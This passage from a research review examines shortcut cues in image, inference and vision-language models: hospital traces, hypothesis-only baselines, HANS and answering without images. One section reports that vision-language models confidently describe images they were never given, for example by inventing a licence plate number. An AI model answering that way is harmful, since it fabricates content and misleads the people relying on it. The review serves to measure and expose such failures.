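In most cases, both methods cut the distraction by roughly half or more, but they lowered accuracy by about one point. The extra random changes also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. Even with default training, the distraction was below five points in deliberately extreme conditions, so the content of the picture usually outweighs these traces in an ordinary ImageNet network.

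### How these cues differ from non-robust features

Like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, compression traces help to predict the label, and people can barely see them. But a feature is non-robust because an attacker can easily reverse it, and it may still be part of the object, whereas an acquisition cue comes from how somebody took or processed the picture.

The categories can overlap, since a faint compression trace may also be easy to reverse. A metal token on an X-ray, however, is an acquisition cue that anybody can see and that a tiny change would not remove. Knowing a cue's origin helps predict when a network will fail, because a new scanner can change every acquisition cue at once, while features of the object itself, such as a dog's nose, stay the same. Acquisition cues are also easier to study, because a researcher can photograph the same object with different cameras.

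### Missing or outvoted?

The pneumonia results suggest that the network used the hospital cue as well as the signs of disease. Within Mount Sinai, where knowing the hospital does not help, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805, about the same as one trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.802). At NIH the figures were 0.733 and 0.750. However, other cues, such as the type of scanner in each department, may have contributed to these scores. The lower Indiana scores after training on very unequal pneumonia rates also suggest that a strong hospital cue can make a network worse at recognizing the disease.

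In a plot of everyday photographs from two categories, the vectors from the network trained at p = 100% separated by compression, and the categories were almost completely mixed. After the extra linear layer corrected the vectors, the categories were easier to separate. The layer can only recombine values already in the vector, and it was trained without object labels, so the original vectors must have contained information about the objects, even though compression had affected them more.

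But a network can encode information about a disease or an object without having a stage that finds it. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looked for small abnormalities in the vectors of five vision transformers, which compute a vector for each patch of an X-ray and one for the whole image. When the researchers added tiny artificial marks, classifiers using the whole-image vector did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.500 to 0.524, but classifiers using only the patches that contained the mark were almost perfect. For real calcifications, nodules and masses, the patch vectors gave an AUC of at least 0.899 in every model.

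In that experiment, the researchers gave the classifier the location of each lesion, using boxes drawn by radiologists. The models had retained the information needed to name an abnormality once someone had located it. For small lesions, a diagnosis based only on the whole-image vector may therefore lack the step of locating the lesion, even if no hospital cue overrides the diagnosis.

A direct test would use four versions of the same X-ray, with and without a lesion, each in the style of two hospitals. Suppose the first hospital's style adds 6 to the log-odds of disease and the lesion adds 2. The network might then classify a sick patient from the second hospital as healthy, but the lesion would still raise the score by 2 in both styles. This would show that the network uses the lesion but that hospital style affects the score more. If the lesion changed nothing in either style, the network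 would not be using it. Tools for making such images already exist. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that edits the findings in real X-rays, and its first results suggest that current diagnostic models may still use shortcuts.

A response to the lesion would not prove that the network locates it first. To test this, researchers could replace the internal vectors of the patches that contain the lesion with those from a healthy version of the same X-ray, and compare the effect with that of replacing the same number of patches elsewhere. They would also have to find where the network represents the lesion's position, and check whether changing that representation makes later layers use a different part of the image.

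## Judging whether one sentence follows from another without comparing them

The way somebody wrote a sentence can reveal its label, just as hospital tokens and compression settings reveal an image's label through the way somebody took or saved the picture. In some datasets, the writers' habits are so regular that a classifier can often identify the label from only one of the two sentences.

The best-known cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to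 catch a stick" is neutral.

An engineer would divide the work into three stages. A parser finds the grammatical structure of each sentence. An aligner then matches parts of one sentence with parts of the other, here "dogs" with "pets", "running" with "sitting" and "field" with "couch". The last stage compares the matched parts and combines the results. The dogs may well be pets, but they can't run through a field and sit on a couch at the same time, so the answer is contradiction.

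Many early systems relied on alignment or hand-designed features, according to *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). Datasets at the time held only thousands or tens of thousands of sentence pairs. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), released in 2015, had 570,000 pairs, which was enough for end-to-end training. MultiNLI followed with more than 400,000 pairs from a wider range of texts, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

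Comparison looks like the hardest of the three stages to skip, because the label describes a relation between two sentences.

### Finding the label in the hypothesis

The premises in SNLI are photo captions. Paid online workers read a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

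One SNLI item shows how this is possible. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | What a comparison involves | Clue in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Adding one woman and two men | "at least" |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Noticing that the premise gives no motive | A clause that states a purpose |
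| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Knowing that a seller takes money | "not" |

Gururangan and colleagues traced these clues to shortcuts workers took to write quickly. For an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "instrument" for a guitar, or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, they added something plausible that the caption left open, such as a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. Cats were common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since the example about two dogs comes from them, and its words "animals" and "outdoors" and its purpose clause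 all turned out to be clues.

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word indicates a label by the share of the word's appearances that come with that label. In their SNLI count, "sleeping" appeared 108 times, and 88% of those hypotheses were contradictions, as were all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody".

They also trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the commonest label on six of them.

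| Dataset | Hypothesis alone | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four, the network gave the most common label every time. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers had written the hypotheses, but the reasons for the gains differed between datasets. FN+ contains hypotheses that a program made by replacing words, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. In a sample of hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it had correctly labelled "entailed". The hypotheses in SPR are about the participants in an event, for example whether they were sentient. A network can use knowledge about the world, rather than a quirk of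 the writers, to guess that experts are sentient and that a campaign isn't.

The clues in SNLI and MultiNLI also carry over to some other datasets. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a hypothesis-only network on SNLI and found that it did better than guessing on MultiNLI and on SICK, a dataset whose sentences were generated by a set of rules. A good score on a second dataset therefore doesn't prove that a network compares the sentences. On JOCI, however, the clues from MultiNLI were misleading, and the network did worse than guessing.

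### Easy and hard items

These classifiers were given only the hypothesis. To find out how much the clues helped networks given both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" items, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three leading networks scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on the clues.

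The gap is suggestive, but it may exist only because items that mislead a word counter are more difficult. The network's overall score of 86.5% is also far above what anyone had obtained from hypotheses alone. Even BERT, a much stronger language model, reaches only about 70% that way, so the network must have used the premise for a good part of the test.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, split the items more sharply, counting as hard those in which every telltale phrase points to a wrong label. In one, the hypothesis is about "a gentleman with no chest hair" who squeezes through a toilet seat. The word "no" suggests contradiction, but the premise describes a bare-chested man doing just that, so the label is entailment. InferSent, a network from before BERT, scored 97.2% on the easy SNLI items and 58.9% on the hard ones. BERT scored 98.2% and 71.2%, and RoBERTa, a version of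 BERT with better training, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. The stronger models' scores fell less on the hard items, but still by more than 20 points.

### Counting the words that two sentences share

SNLI workers also made entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. A network must read both sentences to exploit this pattern, but it needs no grammar.

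McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether networks had learned rules of this kind. It targets three of them, each a special case of the one before:

- The lexical overlap rule accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. It wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence rule accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
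- The constituent rule accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise. It wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

HANS contains 30,000 pairs, generated by a program from sentence templates. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues had good reason to expect networks to learn this rule, because the MultiNLI training set holds 2,158 pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network could handle them with a second crude rule about negation.

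Four networks were trained on MultiNLI. Each cell in the table gives scores for the overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order. HANS has only two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Network | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
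| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost regardless of the grammar. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and linguists 97%, so some of the sentences are tricky. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so people's mistakes don't follow the three rules.

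Two of the networks had a built-in engineered stage. Decomposable Attention matches the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis, a form of alignment that ignores word order. SPINN receives a parse of each sentence from a conventional parser. The parse helped SPINN do slightly better than Decomposable Attention and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent items. But SPINN was still wrong about nine times out of ten, so a network given the result of an engineered stage does not necessarily learn to make much use of it.

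Most of the problem came from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in all six categories. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they also tested it on templates left out of training. It scored 100% on subject-object swaps, but 0% on passive sentences like "The senators were helped by the managers", whether or not the hypothesis followed. When the entailed passives were left out, training still included the non-entailed ones, and BERT may have learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

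### Same score, different rules

The BERT figures above come from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the run 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same MultiNLI pairs. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

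The 100 networks performed almost identically on ordinary MultiNLI items but diverged on HANS. On MultiNLI, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and of the 9,815 items, all of them got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

| Non-entailed items | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap items | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
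| Phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

MultiNLI contains so few pairs that contradict the overlap rule that a network can adopt it with almost no loss of accuracy. How much each network relies on the rule varies by chance, and ordinary test scores don't show the difference.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these 100 networks, one that makes some use of grammar and one that treats a sentence much like a bag of words. It cites a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups occupy separate regions of the space of possible settings. Two networks in the same region are connected by a path of gradual changes along which the error stays low, but a barrier of higher error separates the regions. The two groups therefore seem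 to be distinct solutions. However, even the best network got barely half of the overlap items right, and all 100 failed on passives.

### What a partial-input baseline proves

A partial-input baseline is a model that has to work without a necessary part of the input. The standard example is a hypothesis-only classifier, which sees only the second sentence of each pair. Its success proves that the dataset contains clues to the answer in that sentence, but a network that receives both sentences may have learned something other than how to use those clues.

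Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this reply in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compare the situation to that of a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if a teacher hides half of each example, but may learn to do the task properly if shown the whole example.

To test this, they took SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from an unordered list of words. They left the hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox through a lush green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. A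 network that ignores the premise must give the same answer both times.

They edited 50 items for each of the six possible label changes, then gave the edited items to a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Original label | New label | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
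| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it usually followed the premise even though the hypothesis suggested a different answer. A model that used only unordered words from both sentences scored 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but the last row shows 42%. Their title also overstates the result, since they conclude that networks overcome the clues "in many, but not all, cases".

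A larger study found that the answer depends on the training data. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset. A random premise almost never has anything to do with the hypothesis, so a network that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its mind. They called the share of answers that changed the network's attentiveness. (They left out SNLI, where so many captions mention "a man" that random pairs often do contradict each other.)

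Networks trained on RTE, a smaller and older dataset, changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 47% to 82% for those trained on MultiNLI. T5-large, a language model that scored 89.3% on ordinary MultiNLI items, kept its original answer for 28.5% of the swapped pairs, even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to its training data, it kept only 0.3% of its answers, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. T5-large was evidently capable of checking the premise from the start, but the original MultiNLI training data did too little to require it.

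A strong partial-input baseline was a poor guide to this behaviour. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, models could score very highly with part of the input missing, yet models trained on the full input were about 98% attentive. The swap test also has a limitation, which its authors point out. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a network that only counts shared words will pass the swap test but would fail on HANS.

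Even if a hypothesis-only model does badly, the dataset may still contain clues that are visible only when the two sentences are read together. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial version of SNLI that has a code word in each sentence. For example, when the premise contains A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither sentence alone helps predict the label. A network that reads both can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

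Feng and colleagues found a natural example in SNLI itself. A BERT that saw only hypotheses scored 70.1%. When it also saw the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, eliminating 15% of the errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra noun was "camera", and BERT correctly answered "contradiction". To a person, a camera has no bearing on whether a boy is crying, but captions that end in "camera" often describe somebody smiling at one.

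### When a telltale word counts as an artifact

So far a clue has counted as an artifact if it seemed irrelevant to the task. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should help predict the label by itself. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic one, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. By this standard every correlation between one word and the label is an artifact, even one that also holds outside the dataset.

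They also show how a mild bias produces such correlations. Suppose there are two labels and a word would naturally appear equally often with each. The person collecting the examples throws away a fraction r of those that pair the word with label 0. For every example with label 1 that remains, there are then 1 − r with label 0, so the share with label 1 is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.2, the share is 56%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the bias easier for both researchers and networks to detect.

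To decide whether a word's share p differs from the expected share p₀ by more than luck, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word appears. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word that comes with one label 36% of the time has a z of 0.6 if it appears 100 times and 5.7 if it appears 10,000 times. With 28,000 words to test, z has to exceed about 5 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. A great many SNLI words pass that threshold, among them "for", "to" and "there", which nobody would pick out by eye.

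Networks respond to these weak clues too. When Gardner and colleagues gave a network trained on SNLI only one word as input, the most skewed words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 points compared with the least skewed ones. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers admit, and a word may have less effect inside a sentence.

The strict standard suits some purposes better than others. A company that sorts film reviews loses nothing by counting "amazing" as praise, and Gardner and colleagues agree that it should. But a network that gets the answer from single words doesn't have to work out how the words combine, which is what parsing, aligning and comparing were meant to do.

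### Large language models

The networks in the 2018 to 2020 experiments learned the task from one dataset and picked up the habits of that dataset's writers. Later language models can attempt the task from an instruction, without being trained on SNLI or MultiNLI for that purpose. Elazar and colleagues tested some early ones. Given only an instruction, a 2022 version of GPT-3 was 92.9% attentive on MultiNLI, and Flan-T5-XL was 98.9% attentive. GPT-3's attentiveness fell to 66.0% when the prompt also included one worked example for each label, and to 62.0% with three, even though more examples made it more accurate on ordinary items. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen parts of MultiNLI during training and remembered the labels.

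Large models also have a hypothesis-only cue that comes from their general training rather than from crowd workers. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models from the LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM families tended to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was a statement they had probably seen in training, whatever the premise said. Such a model treats a hypothesis that is true as if it followed from the premise.

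HANS has been public since 2019, so a new model may have trained on it, and a high score would now mean little. Some models still fail newer tests built on the same principle. For example, in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", Qwen3-14B often took the nearest noun, Mary, as the person leaving, when it should be John. But this was one small test of a medium-sized model, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

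The closest modern counterpart to the hypothesis-only classifier is a language model that answers multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three well-known question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the models did better than always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test items did not seem to fully explain these results. The appeal of each option by itself did not seem to either, which suggests that the models were comparing the options.

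Comparing the options can be sensible. If they are Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter, a person might guess that the question asks for the largest planet and choose Jupiter. Balepur and colleagues found that the models could sometimes reconstruct a missing question in this way. In a 2025 follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning often showed the model inferring the missing question, and they argue that success with partial input is not always a flaw. A hypothesis-only classifier that had learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction relied on a simpler word association.

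As with SNLI, a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* They collected 820 existing questions, each with the same options as another question but a different correct answer. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to depend on the options alone.

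Researchers now apply the same distinction to other tasks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models used as judges to identify the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. It tests whether a judge follows a superficial cue by moving the cue within the record of the agent's work and leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible. Srikanth and Rudinger instead keep the cue and change the facts.

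### Was the comparison missing?

The hypothesis-only classifiers certainly did not compare the two sentences, because they were given only the hypothesis. Their results show that about two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI can be labelled correctly without a comparison stage, which is a finding about the datasets.

BERT and the other networks that read both sentences do seem to have compared them, judging by their errors on HANS, although HANS is often cited as proof that they did not really do so. A network cannot tell that all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise unless it checks one sentence against the other. But these networks mostly matched words, and who did what to whom had little influence on the result. In terms of the five possible findings, they did the work of the stage in another way, and did it badly when word order mattered.

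BERT may even have had the grammatical information it needed. Tenney and colleagues could read semantic roles from its vectors, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen thought it unlikely that a short period of training on MultiNLI had erased such information. The 100 repeated runs all began with the same pre-trained BERT, yet some of the resulting networks got two thirds of the subject-object swaps right and others got none, as one would expect if the information was available from the start and only some networks learned to use it. These experiments don't prove this, because they measured only the networks' answers, and nobody removed the grammatical information from the trained networks to see which of them depended on it.

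There is better evidence that later models compare the premise with the hypothesis. RoBERTa changed its answer in most cases when the premise changed, T5-large almost always did after training on swapped pairs, and Flan-T5-XL needed no such training. These tests don't show how the models make the comparison, because a model could pass them by matching phrases, by building a picture of the scene and checking the hypothesis against it, or by combining several partial methods. It is still not known whether any of them parses, aligns and then compares, in that order.

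## Answering questions about images without the image

An engineer's program would answer "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" by detecting the objects in the picture and then comparing their positions. Most current systems for this task are vision-language models, in which one network turns the picture into vectors and a language model processes them together with the question. Researchers can test such a model without the picture, much as they tested inference networks without the premise.

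Networks could answer many questions in the early visual question answering datasets from the wording alone, which inflated their scores. As *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts, researchers responded by rebalancing the data in 2017 and by creating tests in 2018 whose most common answers differed from those in training.

### Removing the images from current benchmarks

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on three medical and three general benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD has yes/no questions about medical scans, MicroVQA covers microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level questions about clinical images. Of the general ones, MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME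 have questions about videos.

Each model answered the questions with the images and again without them. The prompts stayed the same, so they still referred to the missing images. Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes a missing image without any sign of doubt. In a separate test, they asked a wider group of models 200 questions about non-existent images and had GPT-5 check the responses for signs of doubt. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, invented a Texas licence plate with the number "BYR 3342".

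To measure how much of a benchmark a model can answer this way, they define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

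### Subtracting chance

The mirage score is a plain ratio, so it counts lucky guesses as accuracy that the model has kept. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c)/(1 − c). Dividing k without images by k with images gives

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

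With four options, chance accuracy c is 25%. A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60/80, or 75%, and a corrected score of (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64%. If it guessed at random without images and still scored 80% with them, its mirage score would be 31% and its corrected score would be 0.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, applied this correction to a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The uncorrected ratios for two benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model depended on the images much more on BLINK than on MathVerse.

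A model can get some answers right by chance on all six benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used, because they consist entirely or mostly of questions with fixed options. Chance matters most for VQA-RAD, where random guessing would get half the answers right. A model that scored 75% on VQA-RAD with images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

Asadi and colleagues give exact counts for three models on three benchmarks, so those scores can be corrected for chance. The table uses assumed chance levels of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

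| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MMMU-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
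| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the average of the nine scores from 63% to 47%. That is still high for models with no images, but much lower than 70% to 80%.

The counts also conflict with the claim about every model and benchmark. Images added about 37 points to Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM, and each gain was larger than the model's score without images. In these counts, the two medical benchmarks and MMMU-Pro all average about 63%, so the medical scores are no higher. Unless the averages and the counts come from different runs, the high medical scores must come largely from Claude or from VQA-RAD, where chance inflates the score most.

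### A text-only model for chest X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and their answers. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described findings in X-rays it had never received. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions before this training.

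Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The benchmark is certainly flawed. The networks that recognised a patient's hospital at least used the X-ray, whereas this model had only the wording of the questions and options. But a model without vision can't show whether other models use theirs. The comparison with radiologists also favours the text-only model, because it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and they were not.

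Models that haven't had this practice also do well on ReXVQA without the X-rays. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from ten sources. On ReXVQA, the models averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them. Together, these averages give a corrected score of 73%.

### Telling the model to guess

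To look for questions that don't need the image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image can use hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, so information about a dataset seems to affect the model's answers. A simpler explanation is that a model does less work on a question when told to guess. The experiment used one model and one wording, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify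 the mechanism. Under either explanation, a test that asks a model to guess can miss questions that the model could answer without the image.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a way of cleaning existing benchmarks, called B-Clean:

1. Test every model in the comparison without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions that it can answer too.
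4. Test the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied this to three models and three benchmarks, without the optional step. The table shows accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
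| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues stress that the rankings changed on two of them, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, in second and third. After cleaning, those two models were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, and gaps that small could easily be luck.

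B-Clean also removes questions that a model answers correctly by chance. If three models guess independently among four options, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.75³, or 42%. B-Clean would then remove 58% of the questions even if their text contained no clues to the answers. With five options, it would remove 49%. The actual figures were 74% to 77%, so guessing could account for most of the removals. Adding models increases this effect, and ten models guessing among four options would leave only about 6% of the questions.

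Ahmed and colleagues confirmed this with their five models. The rule flagged 61% of their multiple-choice questions, whereas independent guessing would have flagged 70%. It flagged 17.5% of open questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely. B-Clean would be more informative if it removed only questions that a model answers correctly several times in a row, with the options reordered each time.

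### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model may also ignore an image it has received, and its answer alone does not show this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of such answers in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, using questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

To train a probe, they needed examples of answers that did and did not rely on the image. Nobody can observe this directly, so they compared each model's responses with and without the image:

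- They labelled a response as a mirage if the model gave the same answer both times in very similar words.
- They labelled it as not a mirage if, without the image, the model said that it was unsure or couldn't answer.
- They left out cases in which the model answered confidently both times but the answer or the wording changed.

They also had another model rephrase each question in four ways. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage and another did not, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question.

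Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label in 57% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and part of the network. Guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 45% to 67%, and the probes beat it in all but one comparison. The models' internal activations therefore correlate with the labels beyond what the wording of the responses explains.

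But the labels are a weak guide to whether a model used the image. Suppose a model is asked about pneumonia in an X-ray it hasn't been given and guesses "no". It then receives the X-ray, finds no pneumonia and says "no" again in similar words. This would count as a mirage even though the model checked the image. The probes may also respond to differences between the rephrased questions, and a classifier trained on the responses cannot rule this out.

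The highest accuracies, up to 98%, came from probes given the difference between the internal values with and without the image. These probes had an unfair advantage because the second label depends on whether the model's answer expresses uncertainty when the image is missing, and the internal values from that run can indicate whether it does.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, the question leads it to form an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few textual clues. They present this as a hypothesis, since they have not altered anything inside the models to see whether the answers would change.

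### What a correct answer without the image proves
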